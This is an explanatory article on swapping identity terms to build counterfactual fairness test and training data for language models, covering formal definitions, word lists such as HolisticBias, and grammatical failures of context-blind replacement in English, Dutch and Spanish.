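# Swapping identity terms with word lists to make counterfactual fairness data, and where context-blind replacement fails

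## What identity-term substitution is for

Identity-term substitution is a technique for testing and training language systems so that they treat social groups alike. A program replaces the name of one group in a text with the name of another, so that "Some people are gay" becomes "Some people are straight", and a researcher compares the system's outputs for the two versions. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) gave this pair to a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful enough to make readers leave a discussion. The classifier rated the first sentence 98% likely to be toxic and the second 2%. It gave "Some people are Muslim" 46%, "Some people are Jewish" 28% and "Some people are Christian" 4%. Students at Carleton College later rebuilt the experiment in *CS Comps Replication*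 and got similar results, with 99% and 3% for the first pair.

None of these sentences insults anyone. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, had already traced the same fault in a similar classifier to its training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. A website that deleted every high-scoring comment would have made it harder for people to talk about being gay.

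Identity terms are words or phrases that indicate a person's demographic group, such as "gay", "straight" and "Muslim". Replacing one with another creates a counterfactual pair, the original text and its altered copy, in which only the group is meant to differ. The small networks used as classifiers in 2017 and 2018 are now obsolete, but researchers still test whether a current model's output would change if the text named another group.

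### The formal condition

Garg and colleagues turned the question into a condition that a program can check. Write f(x) for the score that a classifier f gives to a text x, and Φ(x) for the set of altered versions of x that some procedure generates. The classifier is counterfactually fair with respect to Φ if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. For the opening pair the difference is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so the classifier fails at any tolerance below that.

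This does not specify how Φ makes its versions. In the special case that Garg and colleagues call counterfactual token fairness, Φ only exchanges words. The tester fixes a set of identity terms, and groups whose names are not in the set go untested. For each pair of terms, a and a′, Φ replaces every a in the text with a′ and every a′ with a, so "gay and straight couples" becomes "straight and gay couples". If the text contains neither term, that pair yields no counterfactual. Φ(x) collects the results for all pairs. Garg and colleagues used 50 terms in their experiment, so a text that contains just one of them has 49 counterfactuals.

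The condition requires ratings to be equal, not correct. When the same researchers replaced every identity term in the training data with a single placeholder, the resulting model rated "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 61% each, so the ratings were equal but both wrong.

A chatbot's answers are texts, which can't be subtracted from one another, so *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition for models that write freely. When two prompts share all their content except the demographic expression, the answers must have about the same distribution of what the paper calls behaviours: conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Names and pronouns in the answers may differ. No general formula extracts these behaviours from a text, so training instead uses the quality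 score that a separate model gives each answer.

### How this differs from the causal definition

The term "counterfactual fairness" comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, where it means something more demanding. A decision about a person is fair, on their definition, if it would have been the same in a world where that person had belonged to a different group. In symbols,

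P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. Here A is the person's group, X is everything else on record about the person, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the system would have made had the group been a′. Working out the right-hand side takes a causal model and three steps. The analyst infers from the record what background factors probably lie behind it, sets the group to a′, and then recalculates everything that the group influences. A word swap has no counterpart to that last step.

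Swapping identity words can miss unfairness that the causal definition catches. "Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer who prices by colour will overcharge them. The causal definition counts this as unfair because the same customer, had they been of another race, might have been driving a blue car. If the insurer's model reads a written customer file, swapping the word for the customer's race leaves the red car in the file. A model that ignores the race word and prices by colour will therefore give the same output and pass the swap test, so passing shows at most that the model's output does not depend on the listed words.

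The narrower version does have an advantage. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone who applies the causal definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. This is especially awkward for race because, if race is a social construction, it is doubtful that one can change a person's race, and all that goes with it, and still have the same person. Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the words of a text rather than a person's identity, which is at least a well-defined operation. But Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every such edit changes the wording along with the group, so it does not perfectly isolate the change of group.

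### Test pairs and training data

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, used swapped text in both of the ways that have since become standard. For testing, they compared a model's scores on matched sentences. One of their language models, which predict the next word of a text, gave "doctor" a log-probability of −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a", and gave "nurse" −8.99 and −8.97. This means the model assigned "doctor" about 5% more probability after "he", and "nurse" about 2% more after "she". Both gaps are small but match the stereotypes, and averaging such gaps over many occupations gives a measure of bias.

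Their other use was counterfactual data augmentation. For each training example, a text x with its correct answer y, the method adds the swapped text with the same y. If every sentence about a man also occurs with a woman in it, gender no longer helps to predict anything else. *It's All in the Name* (2019) illustrates the simplest variant, which uses 124 pairs of gendered words, with the sentence "the woman cleaned the kitchen". The method adds "the man cleaned the kitchen", and the model trains on both.

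Some practitioners replace the original sentence with the swapped one so that the data do not double in size. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) do this with a probability of one half per sentence in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. The method is the baseline in a set of tools meant to help developers meet the European AI Act's requirements on biased data.

Substitution errors are easier to catch in a test set than in augmented training data, because a test set can be small enough for someone to read every pair, while augmentation soon produces more text than anyone will check.

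### Templates and natural text

Templates, which are sentences with a slot for the identity term, are one of the two main sources of text for swapping. Dixon and colleagues wrote harmless templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", and hostile ones, such as "I hate all …". They filled these with a wide range of terms to get 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses templates for requests for advice, with slots for age, gender and nationality. Each slot has two possible values, which gives eight versions of every prompt.

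With a template, the writer decides once whether the sentence is toxic, and can choose wording for which that decision holds whatever term fills the slot. But fixed patterns reduce linguistic diversity, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*. In *SCOPE*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about small template sets, and had a language model write 120,640 pairs on 1,438 topics instead.

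Naturally occurring text has the variety that templates lack. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), for instance, swaps people's names in four genres of English writing. But natural sentences were not written with swaps in mind, and a longer text has more context that the new word can clash with. For this reason, Garg and colleagues measured fairness only on comments of at most ten words or word-like units. Zhang and colleagues add in their survey that natural text may carry its own social biases, which makes it hard to tell the model's bias from the data's.

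A single project may use both real posts and templates. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of social media posts for 85 Dutch identity terms. They found 2,649 posts, roughly a tenth of the collection, that contained at least one of the terms. They then swapped the terms using a list, which produced 20,393 new posts for training. For the fairness test, they used templates.

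### The basic algorithm

*Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) describes the usual procedure for pairs of words, and Görge and colleagues drew nearly the same procedure from earlier work. Its basic steps are as follows.

1. Make a list that links each identity term to its counterpart: woman–man, she–he, queen–king.
2. Go through the text and look up each word in the list.
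3. If the text contains no listed word, set it aside, because there is nothing to swap.
4. Otherwise replace each listed word with its counterpart and leave the rest alone.
5. For a test, give both texts to the system and compare the outputs. For training, add the new text to the data with the old text's label.

Step 4 has to happen in a single pass. A program that first changed every "men" to "women" and then every "women" to "men" would turn "men and women" into "men and men". With more than two groups, the step runs once for each alternative.

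This is word-list substitution. In the plain form given here, it is context-blind because the program checks each word without checking the words around it. The method is still in use. Demir and colleagues run a list-based swap on every answer their model produces during training, exchanging "black" and "white" among other words. They had to add rules, including a list of phrases to leave alone, so that the swap would not alter names like "White House".

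### When a pair is valid

Lu and colleagues wrote that the new sentences must stay "semantically and grammatically sound" for augmentation to do no damage. They also assumed that a properly made swap leaves the correct answer unchanged. The algorithm above does not check whether the new text is grammatical, makes sense, or has the same correct answer.

Pronouns are the simplest case in which substitution breaks the grammar. "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", but a list that maps "her" only to "him" produces "him teacher was proud of him". If a classifier scores that sentence differently from the original, the cause may be the broken grammar rather than the change of gender.

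Swapping identity terms can produce a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense. The stock example, which *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats, is "he has hot flashes because of menopause", made from an ordinary sentence about a woman. A grammar checker would not flag it.

The correct answer is the hardest of the three to check because it depends on the task as well as the text. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" are both normal English, but only the first is a familiar insult, so a toxicity classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A program that rates the mood of a text should give "My grandmother found a lump in her breast" the same score as the same sentence about a grandfather, but a program that estimates the risk of cancer should not.

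Such cases are not rare. Demir and colleagues had a language model review 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, following a policy they had developed with domain experts. The model classified 1,737 pairs as calling for the same response, 379 as calling for different responses, and 466 as acceptable either way. So in about a third of the pairs, a difference between the two answers would not by itself be a fault.

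Collecting more pairs does not solve this problem. One sample pair from Parziale and colleagues' collection is the question "In your opinion, how does ease of employment affect men?" and the same question about women. An informed answer might well differ between the two. Someone has to decide whether it should, and Demir and colleagues concede that their labels depend on contestable judgements about when a person's group ought to matter.

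## Building the list of descriptors and nouns

A substitution program can swap only the words on its list. Whoever writes the list therefore partly determines the result by choosing which groups to cover, which terms to use for them, and which term should replace which.

The HolisticBias list is a good example because the Meta researchers who built it recorded most of their choices. *I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) lists its 594 descriptors, words or phrases that attach an identity to a noun, such as "Deaf" or "with a disability". A program joins each descriptor to a person noun, such as "grandmother", and puts the phrase into one of 26 templates. One result is "What do you think about Deaf grandmothers?"

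### Which groups

Earlier lists were narrower. The 124 pairs that Lu and colleagues picked by hand cover only gender, and only men and women. Dixon and colleagues also chose their identity terms by hand and report 51, although Garg and colleagues, who reused the set, count 50. The 13 terms that Dixon and colleagues print are mostly names of sexual orientations, races and religions, along with "transgender", "atheist" and "feminist".

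HolisticBias has 13 axes. Ten of them are ability, age, body type, gender and sex, nationality, political ideology, race and ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, and socioeconomic class. A cultural axis has terms such as "hipster" and "Gen-Z", and an axis called "characteristics" ranges from marital status to military service. The last axis is a control with eight supposedly meaningless words, such as "blicket", which show how a model handles unfamiliar descriptors.

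The wider coverage exposed faults that a list of gendered pairs would have missed. For example, when the researchers told Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 "I'm an autistic dad", its reply began "I'm sorry to hear that".

Most other test sets cover fewer groups. In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of prompts on 12 demographic axes. The set they built from HolisticBias covered 11, and none of the others covered more than six. Only their set included age, body type, class or culture.

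The list has gaps within the axes too. To keep it manageable, Smith and colleagues limited nationalities to American and those of ten countries from which many US immigrants come, so it includes "Guatemalan" but not "Nigerian" or "German". They modelled the subdivisions of race on the 2020 US census, which groups "Middle Eastern" with "European" under white. A program that swapped terms only between subdivisions would never compare the two.

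### Which terms

Smith and colleagues first brainstormed terms for each axis. They then looked up each term's 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together, and kept the relevant ones. They also took synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. Finally, they asked more than two dozen people for corrections and additions. The group included specialists in racial justice and in the language of disability, and members of Asian American, Black, Latino and LGBTQ+ communities.

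When reviewers objected to a term in common use, the researchers kept it and added a label. They labeled "handicapped" and "wheelchair-bound" as "dispreferred", and "Latinx" as "polarizing/debated". They kept such terms because people still type them and training data still contain them, so a tester needs to know how a model responds to them. The researchers excluded outright slurs, which a blocklist can catch.

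The list includes "trailer trash" and "hideous", so Meta's description of it as built from terms people use to identify themselves is only partly accurate.

The published table labels reviewed terms on only four axes: ability, body type, nationality, and race and ethnicity. No term on the gender axis has a label, so the lack of one on "hermaphrodite" does not show that reviewers accepted it. The list also doesn't always include a better word for a labeled term. For example, it marks "Arabic" as dispreferred for people but does not contain "Arab".

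Two names for the same group can produce different results. One of the tests used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to measure perplexity, which is higher when a text is less probable under the model. In the template "I love …", "able-bodied" had one of the lowest perplexities on the ability axis and "non-disabled" had one of the highest. A tester who compared "dyslexic" with only one of these terms would get a different gap depending on which term they chose.

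### Person nouns and the missing sentences

HolisticBias has 30 person nouns: ten for women, such as "sister", eleven for men, such as "grandpa", and nine that leave gender open, such as "veteran". If every descriptor went with every noun in every template, the number of sentences would be

594 × 30 × 26 = 463,320.

Smith and colleagues report 459,758, which is 3,562 fewer. To account for the difference, each of the 26 templates would have to be missing 137 descriptor–noun combinations.

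A rule in the notes to the list explains this number. Four descriptors, "Filipina", "Filipina-American", "Latina" and "lesbian", go only with the ten nouns for women, so each of them misses 20 nouns. Three others, "Filipino", "Filipino-American" and "Latino", go only with the eleven nouns for men and miss 19 each:

(4 × 20) + (3 × 19) = 137, and 137 × 26 = 3,562.

Because the rule also excludes gender-neutral nouns, the data contain "gay parent" but not "lesbian parent", and "Hispanic veteran" but not "Latino veteran". The rule accounts for the whole difference, so the researchers cannot have removed any other combinations, and the data must include "childless mother", "unmarried wife" and "ninety-year-old kid". If a model responds strangely to one of these, the cause may be the contradiction in the phrase rather than the group it names.

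The choice of nouns also affects any average over the sentences. At least 18 of the 30 nouns name a family relation, and none names a civilian occupation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their list has no nouns specifically for non-binary people.

### Choosing a counterpart

Unlike a program that edits existing text, HolisticBias doesn't need a counterpart for each descriptor, because its templates have a slot that every descriptor can fill in turn.

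English has many ready-made gender pairs, such as "king" and "queen". If a list covers only men and women, each word needs just one partner. But some pairs in Lu and colleagues' list are far from equivalent, such as "bachelor" and "spinster" or "governor" and "matron". The list also pairs "lady" with "gentleman" but "ladies" with "lords", and it omits "gentlemen". A program that followed the list would turn "ladies and gentlemen" into "lords and gentlemen".

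Pairs that treat a gender-neutral word as masculine do more damage. The list pairs "manager" with "manageress", "poet" with "poetess" and "millionaire" with "millionairess". Since swaps run in both directions, "She is a manager" becomes "He is a manageress".

Such pairs can defeat the purpose of augmentation. Suppose a training set contains "He is a manager" 80 times and "She is a manager" 20 times. Swapping adds 80 copies of "She is a manageress" and 20 of "He is a manageress", so "manager" still goes with "he" four times out of five in the combined data. If "manager" were not on the list, the combined data would have 100 sentences of each kind.

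These pairs have lasted because researchers reuse lists. The word list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) has much the same entries, including "manager" and "manageress", and even "boars" and "sows".

Religious terms don't form natural pairs. HolisticBias has 39 religion descriptors, which makes 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 possible pairs. Some of the terms include others, so replacing "Catholic" with "Christian" or "Sunni" with "Muslim" makes the text less specific without changing the person's religion. Ethnic terms such as "Korean" and "Asian" overlap in the same way.

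Disability terms are hard to pair because people seldom name the majority. Few writers would call someone a "hearing woman" unless deafness was already the subject. HolisticBias includes "Deaf" but not "hearing", and "blind" but not "sighted". "A Deaf woman" could be swapped for "a nondisabled woman", "a blind woman" or "a woman", and each swap tests something different.

Age does not divide into pairs either. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) had people rewrite nearly 100,000 passages and gave them a target group instead of a replacement word. One writer had to change an eleven-year-old into someone aged 18 to 44 and chose "eighteen", though any age in that range would have met the instruction.

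A list that allows each term only one counterpart can hide a large difference. Garg and colleagues found toxicity scores for "Some people are …" that differ by 0.18 between "Muslim" and "Jewish" and by 0.42 between "Muslim" and "Christian". A tester who tolerates differences of up to 0.2 would pass the classifier if the list paired "Muslim" with "Jewish", but fail it if the list paired "Muslim" with "Christian".

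Terms can be swapped without giving each one a fixed partner. Garg and colleagues tested every pair of terms. This is thorough but produces many copies of each text, so they drew replacements at random for training. Qian and colleagues also drew target groups at random when they altered a large body of training text, which kept the text at its original size.

Smith and colleagues compared every pair of descriptors within an axis and measured the share of pairs for which the model's perplexities differed significantly. For GPT-2 and the template "I love …", this share was 78% for characteristics and 38% for nationality. They count any difference as bias, even a harmless one, so a high percentage is a reason to examine an axis more closely but is not yet evidence of harm.

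### Words with more than one meaning

Qian and colleagues note that "Black" and "white" are often missing from word lists because they usually describe colours. *TIDE* (2023) also gives "black" as an example of a word whose multiple senses make it hard for a program to detect identity terms. Leaving these words out keeps a program from altering phrases like "black coffee" and "white paint", but it also removes two of the most common racial terms in American English from the test.

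Similarly, lists often leave out singular "they" because a program can't easily tell it from the plural. Without it on the list, the program will usually miss references to non-binary people in a text, and it can't create such references by changing "she" or "he" to "they".

HolisticBias includes "Black", "white", "straight", "single" and "hot". Its templates always attach these words to a person, so they are safe to include. A program that searched ordinary text with the same list would wrongly find identities in "a straight line" and "a single example". The templates do not remove every ambiguity, however. BlenderBot 2.0 often gave confused replies to messages with "pan", "ace" and "poly", although these words were common in its training data.

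Some pairs in Lu and colleagues' list have the same problem. The list includes "sire" and "dam", the terms for an animal's father and mother, so a context-blind program would turn "the dam burst" into "the sire burst". In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) report that a sentence from a collection of real biographies, "Memory received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy", became "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy".

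People sometimes make such errors too. An annotator marking identity terms for Qian and colleagues marked "old" in "plain old pain" as a reference to age. A second annotator, assigned to rewrite the passage, noticed the mistake and left the phrase unchanged.

### Words missing from the list

If the list is missing a word, a text can end up only partly changed. Tokpo and Calders found a biography that said "Laura discovered her passion for programming after teaching herself some Python". The program's list did not include "herself", so it produced "Anthony discovered his passion for programming after teaching herself some Python".

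That program used the method from *It's All in the Name*, which adds paired first names to Lu and colleagues' list. The original list also lacks "himself" and "herself", and adding thousands of names did not fix that. It includes "manager" without "managers", and "masters" without "master". Anyone who reuses a list can find most such gaps by checking that it has the singular and plural of each noun and every form of each pronoun.

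Ready-made tools also make mistakes. Qian and colleagues tried two text-editing toolkits, AugLy and TextFlint, on a sentence about a woman who kisses "her friends cheek" and then sits down beside her. AugLy changed the quoted words to "him friends cheek", using the wrong form of the pronoun, and TextFlint changed nothing. TextFlint's failure is harder to notice in a test, because a tester who compares a sentence with an identical copy will find no difference and may conclude that the model is fair.

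If the list omits a term, the group it names may get little benefit from training. Garg and colleagues trained a classifier to give a comment and its swapped versions similar scores, using 35 of their terms and holding others back. The average score difference between a non-toxic comment and its swapped versions fell from 0.140 to 0.002 for the 35 terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for the held-out terms.

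### Who decides, and for how long

Lu and colleagues and Dixon and colleagues relied on their own judgement to choose terms, while Smith and colleagues brought in people from some of the groups concerned. Qian and colleagues had more than 500 paid online workers decide which words in a passage revealed someone's gender, race or age. This avoids a fixed list during rewriting, but the researchers still used a list of 785 terms to help find suitable passages. It also means that what counts as an identity term depends on the worker, and one marked "Scots" as a term for race in an account of a medieval battle.

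Consulting members of a group does not settle every question, because they may disagree. Smith and colleagues say that their labels are not authoritative, and that a word can be offensive from an outsider but welcome from a member of the group. They still defend using lists. Some methods of measuring bias need no list of terms, but it is then hard to be sure that they include everyone. A written list can be wrong about a group or leave it out, but readers can see that and object.

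Usage also changes. Smith and colleagues cite a history of American racial labels that runs from "colored" through "Negro" and "Black" to "African American". They therefore publish HolisticBias as a "living" data set and invite additions. By 2023, when Esiobu and colleagues used version 1.1, it had grown to more than 700 terms. Testers need to report the version with their results, because the same model can get a different score when the list changes.

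## Matching part of speech and grammatical form

A list can supply a counterpart for each identity term, but the counterpart also has to fit the grammar of the sentence. This problem is often easy to miss in English because many identity terms can be either adjectives or nouns. "Muslim" is an adjective in "a Muslim woman" and a noun in "She is a Muslim", but "Jewish" is only an adjective. A program that replaces "Muslim" with "Jewish" will correctly turn the first phrase into "a Jewish woman", but it will turn the second into the ungrammatical "She is a Jewish". Using "Jew" as the counterpart fixes the second phrase but turns the first into "a Jew woman", which uses a noun where an adjective is needed and is also a familiar form of insult.

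The grammatical class of a word in its sentence, such as noun, adjective or pronoun, is its part of speech. To match it, a list needs several forms for each group:

| Term | Describing a noun | Singular noun slot | Plural noun slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | a Muslim woman | a Muslim | Muslims |
| Jewish | a Jewish woman | a Jew | Jews |
| Irish | an Irish woman | an Irish person | Irish people |
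| gay | a gay woman | a gay person | gay people |
| with a disability | a woman with a disability | a person with a disability | people with disabilities |

Bauer and colleagues' Dutch dictionary keeps nouns and adjectives apart within each identity group, so a noun for gender can only be swapped for another noun for gender. They compared it with a method that tried every term in every slot and kept the sentences whose probability under GPT-2 was at least as high as the original's. That method put the adjective for "Turkish" where Dutch needs a noun, and the sentence passed the GPT-2 filter.

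The dictionary reduced such mistakes but did not eliminate them. The Dutch word "Chinese" can be a noun or an adjective, so a program that uses only the word itself cannot determine which list to use. A replacement with the right part of speech can also have the wrong meaning. In "speak Dutch", the program replaced "Dutch" with another word from the adjective list and produced "speak Latina".

### Nouns that sound hostile

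"Gay" and "black" can both be nouns, so a program that checks only grammar would accept "a gay" and "blacks". In *Illegal is not a Noun*, Palmer, Robinson and Phillips (2017) studied the tone of four adjectives, "female", "gay", "illegal" and "poor", when people use them as nouns. A linguist judged about 2,100 uses from social media, blogs, news and debates. Of the 1,649 noun uses, 67% were pejorative, and another 13% mimicked contempt as satire. Of the 410 adjective uses, only two were pejorative.

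The researchers had searched for hostile examples, so the 67% does not show how often these nouns are hostile in general. They therefore collected recent tweets without regard to tone and had five online workers rate the target word in each of 800 tweets. Most raters found the word negative in 51% of the noun cases and 33.5% of the adjective cases. This gap is much smaller than the earlier one but is in the same direction. The measurement is also rough because a program assigned the parts of speech and some raters seem to have judged the whole tweet instead of the word.

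Palmer and colleagues attribute the effect to a difference in how adjectives and nouns describe people. An adjective gives a person one characteristic among many, while a noun puts the person in a category and evokes that category's stereotypes. Some group nouns, such as "Muslims" and "Koreans", are ordinary words rather than insults, though even an ordinary noun can become distancing after "the", as in "the Mexicans" compared with "the Mexican people".

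A swap in a fairness test can therefore change the tone as well as the group. Suppose a program turns "My neighbours are Christians" into "My neighbours are gays", and a toxicity classifier gives the second sentence a higher score. The higher score may be due to the group, the noun "gays" or both. A tester can separate the two by also scoring "My neighbours are gay people". If this version scores closer to the original sentence, the noun accounted for part of the gap.

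The repair can also make the new sentence milder than the original. If the program changes "I can't stand the gays" to "I can't stand straight people", it removes the contemptuous noun, and a lower score would be partly justified. English has no equally loaded noun for straight people, so this pair cannot be made fully equivalent.

### Position, number, capitals and articles

Many descriptors have to follow the noun. HolisticBias places each descriptor before or after the noun, depending on the phrase. A program that edits existing text has to move words instead. To replace "Deaf" with "with a disability", it must turn "a Deaf woman" into "a woman with a disability" and change the verb in "She is Deaf" to get "She has a disability".

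Some entries on descriptor lists are nouns rather than adjectives. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023), which translates part of HolisticBias into 50 languages, includes the descriptors "homemaker" and "orphan" and the template "I have friends who are … people". Filling the slot mechanically would give "homemaker people", but the dataset has "I have friends who are homemakers", which drops "people" and makes the descriptor plural.

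A replacement must also match the original in number. The word list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* pairs the singular "baron" with the plural "baronesses", so "a baron" becomes "a baronesses". It also pairs "barons" with "baronesses", so "baronesses" has two possible replacements in the other direction. A program that keeps only the last entry it reads for each word will replace the plural "baronesses" with the singular "baron".

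A replacement term should take a capital at the start of a sentence, so "Women voted" becomes "Men voted", and keep its usual capitalisation elsewhere. A program that copies the original's lower case will turn "some gay people" into "some muslim people". Capitalisation can also affect meaning, since "Deaf" usually refers to a community that shares a sign language and "deaf" to hearing loss. Most language models represent capitalised and lower-case words differently, so a careless change of case alters the input in a way the tester did not intend.

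The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word. Replacing "Korean" with "Asian" in "a Korean man" gives "a Asian man" unless the program corrects the article. A rule based on the first letter usually works, but it fails on two of the descriptors that Costa-jussà and colleagues use, "Unitarian" and "one-percenter", which begin with a vowel letter but a consonant sound. It also fails on "HIV-positive", which begins with a consonant letter but a vowel sound. The program should choose the article last, after moving any descriptor, because "an Asian woman" needs a different article once it becomes "a woman with a disability".

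### "Her", "his" and "hers"

Pronouns are the best-known case in which English needs the part of speech, because "her" corresponds to two masculine words. This sentence contains every form that causes trouble:

"Her teacher praised her, and the prize was hers."

The first "her" is a determiner, a word that introduces a noun, here "teacher". The second is the object of "praised". "Hers" stands alone in place of "her prize". A program that knows these roles can use the following table:

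| Word | Role | Masculine form | Form with singular "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | determiner ("her teacher") | his | their |
| her | object ("praised her") | him | them |
| hers | stands alone ("was hers") | his | theirs |

The result is "His teacher praised him, and the prize was his."

A word list without part-of-speech tags can map "her" to only one word, so it gets one of the two uses wrong in "Her teacher praised her, and the prize was hers." Mapping "her" to "him" produces "Him teacher praised him, and the prize was his." Mapping it to "his" produces "His teacher praised his, and the prize was his." If the list also lacks "hers", that word stays unchanged in both outputs.

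The masculine sentence has a different ambiguity. "Him" always becomes "her", so an entry such as "him → her", which *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) gives as an example from its dictionary, is safe in that direction. But "his" can be a determiner or stand alone:

| Word | Role | Feminine form |
|---|---|---|
| his | determiner ("his teacher") | her |
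| his | stands alone ("was his") | hers |
| him | object ("praised him") | her |

A list that always changes "his" to "her" turns "His teacher praised him, and the prize was his" into "Her teacher praised her, and the prize was her." A list that always changes "his" to "hers" begins the sentence with "Hers teacher".

The standard solution is a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word with its grammatical class. *It's All in the Name* recounts that Lu and colleagues used one in the improved version of their method to choose between "his" and "him". In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) used a tagger for "her" but always changed "his" to "her", reasoning that sentences needing "hers" are rare. This shortcut is reasonable for training data, where a few bad sentences among many do little harm.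 In a small test set, whoever writes the sentences should check for "his" at the end of a clause.

### When the tagger is wrong

Tagging errors often produce obviously broken sentences, like those above, but the more troublesome ones produce grammatical sentences. In "I saw her duck", "her" is a determiner if the speaker saw a bird, and an object pronoun if the speaker saw a woman lower her head. The masculine versions are "I saw his duck" and "I saw him duck", respectively. If the tagger picks the wrong reading, the swapped sentence describes a different event, and a grammar check can't detect the error.

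Taggers also have difficulty with the nouns that Palmer and colleagues studied. The taggers they tried in 2017 mostly recognised plurals such as "gays" as nouns, but often marked "gay" in "a gay" as an adjective, its more usual class. A substitution program that relied on this label would choose a replacement from its adjective list and could write "a Jewish", the kind of error that matching parts of speech is meant to prevent. Palmer and colleagues wrote a filter that looks for phrases that begin with a word such as "a" or "the" and end in an adjective. If a verb or the end of the sentence comes next, the filter changes the adjective label to a noun.

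Tagging errors cause a further problem when two versions of a text need matching swaps. Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023), in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, made swapped training data for grammar-correction programs, with each example pairing a faulty sentence with its corrected version. A tagger may label the same "her" differently in the two sentences, partly because it handles ungrammatical text less well, and the swap would then add a difference unrelated to the original mistake. The researchers therefore swapped terms in the corrected sentence first, aligned the two versions word by word and applied the same swaps to the faulty one. They discarded examples in which the swaps did not match.

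### Singular "they"

Changing "she" to "he" doesn't affect the verb, but changing "she" to "they" can require a different verb form, even when "they" refers to one person. "She is" becomes "they are", "she has" becomes "they have" and "she sings" becomes "they sing", while verbs such as "can" and "went" stay the same. The contraction "she's" has to become "they're" in "she's late" and "they've" in "she's left".

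The program must also find the right verb, which may not be next to the pronoun. "She often sings, and her brother dances" should become "They often sing, and their brother dances", with "dances" unchanged. To find the verbs that agree with the pronoun, Lund and colleagues used a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. A second tool then supplied the new verb forms. The researchers replaced "herself" with "themself" rather than "themselves" because it is more clearly singular.

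An automatic grammar corrector used in place of these steps may undo the swap. Lund and colleagues give two typical examples, in which "I asked Alex their phone number" becomes "his phone number" and "They are a linguist" becomes "They are linguists". They tested three correction systems, published between 2020 and 2022, on 195 passages with and without singular "they". The systems' scores, which combine how many errors they found with how many of their corrections were right, were 6.2 to 9.5 points lower with singular "they". When masculine and feminine words were exchanged in 556 passages, each score changed by less than one point.

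A gap on singular "they" can reveal a real fault in a model, unlike a gap caused by "him teacher". A model trained on few examples of singular "they" may treat "they are a linguist" as equally odd, but people do write it about real people. Lund and colleagues accordingly treat poor handling of singular "they" as a harm in itself. This makes correct verb agreement important, because with "they is a linguist" a tester could not tell whether a gap came from the model's unfamiliarity with the pronoun or from the error in the test.

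Some projects use a separate tool for "they" because it needs so much extra work. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), a test built from 2,000 medical questions, used a large language model to swap "he" and "she" and a gender-neutral rewriting program to produce the versions with "they".

### Languages in which one change forces others

In English, few words apart from pronouns and some nouns show gender. In many other languages, articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs must agree with the noun in gender. In Spanish, "The German engineer is very skilled" is "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" for a man and "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta" for a woman. A word list that replaces only "ingeniero" with "ingeniera" changes one of the four words that need changing. In Hebrew, verbs may need to change too, because they also show gender.

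Grammatical agreement causes errors even in tests that are not about gender. Bauer and colleagues found "jong" ("young") in a Dutch sentence that needed "jonge", because the adjective takes an ending before a plural noun. To keep their list simple, they had included only one form of each adjective, such as "Marokkaans" ("Moroccan") but not "Marokkaanse".

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a general method for changing a noun's gender and everything that depends on it. The paper illustrates the method's four steps with "Los ingenieros son expertos" ("The male engineers are skilled").

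1. Analyse the sentence. Software reduces each word to its dictionary form, labels its part of speech and its grammatical features, and works out which words depend on which. "Ingenieros" becomes "ingeniero", noun, masculine, plural.
2. Change the gender label of the chosen noun from masculine to feminine.
3. Infer which other labels must now change. Here the article and the adjective become feminine, while the verb "son" has no gender and stays as it is.
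4. Produce the word forms that match the new labels: "Las ingenieras son expertas".

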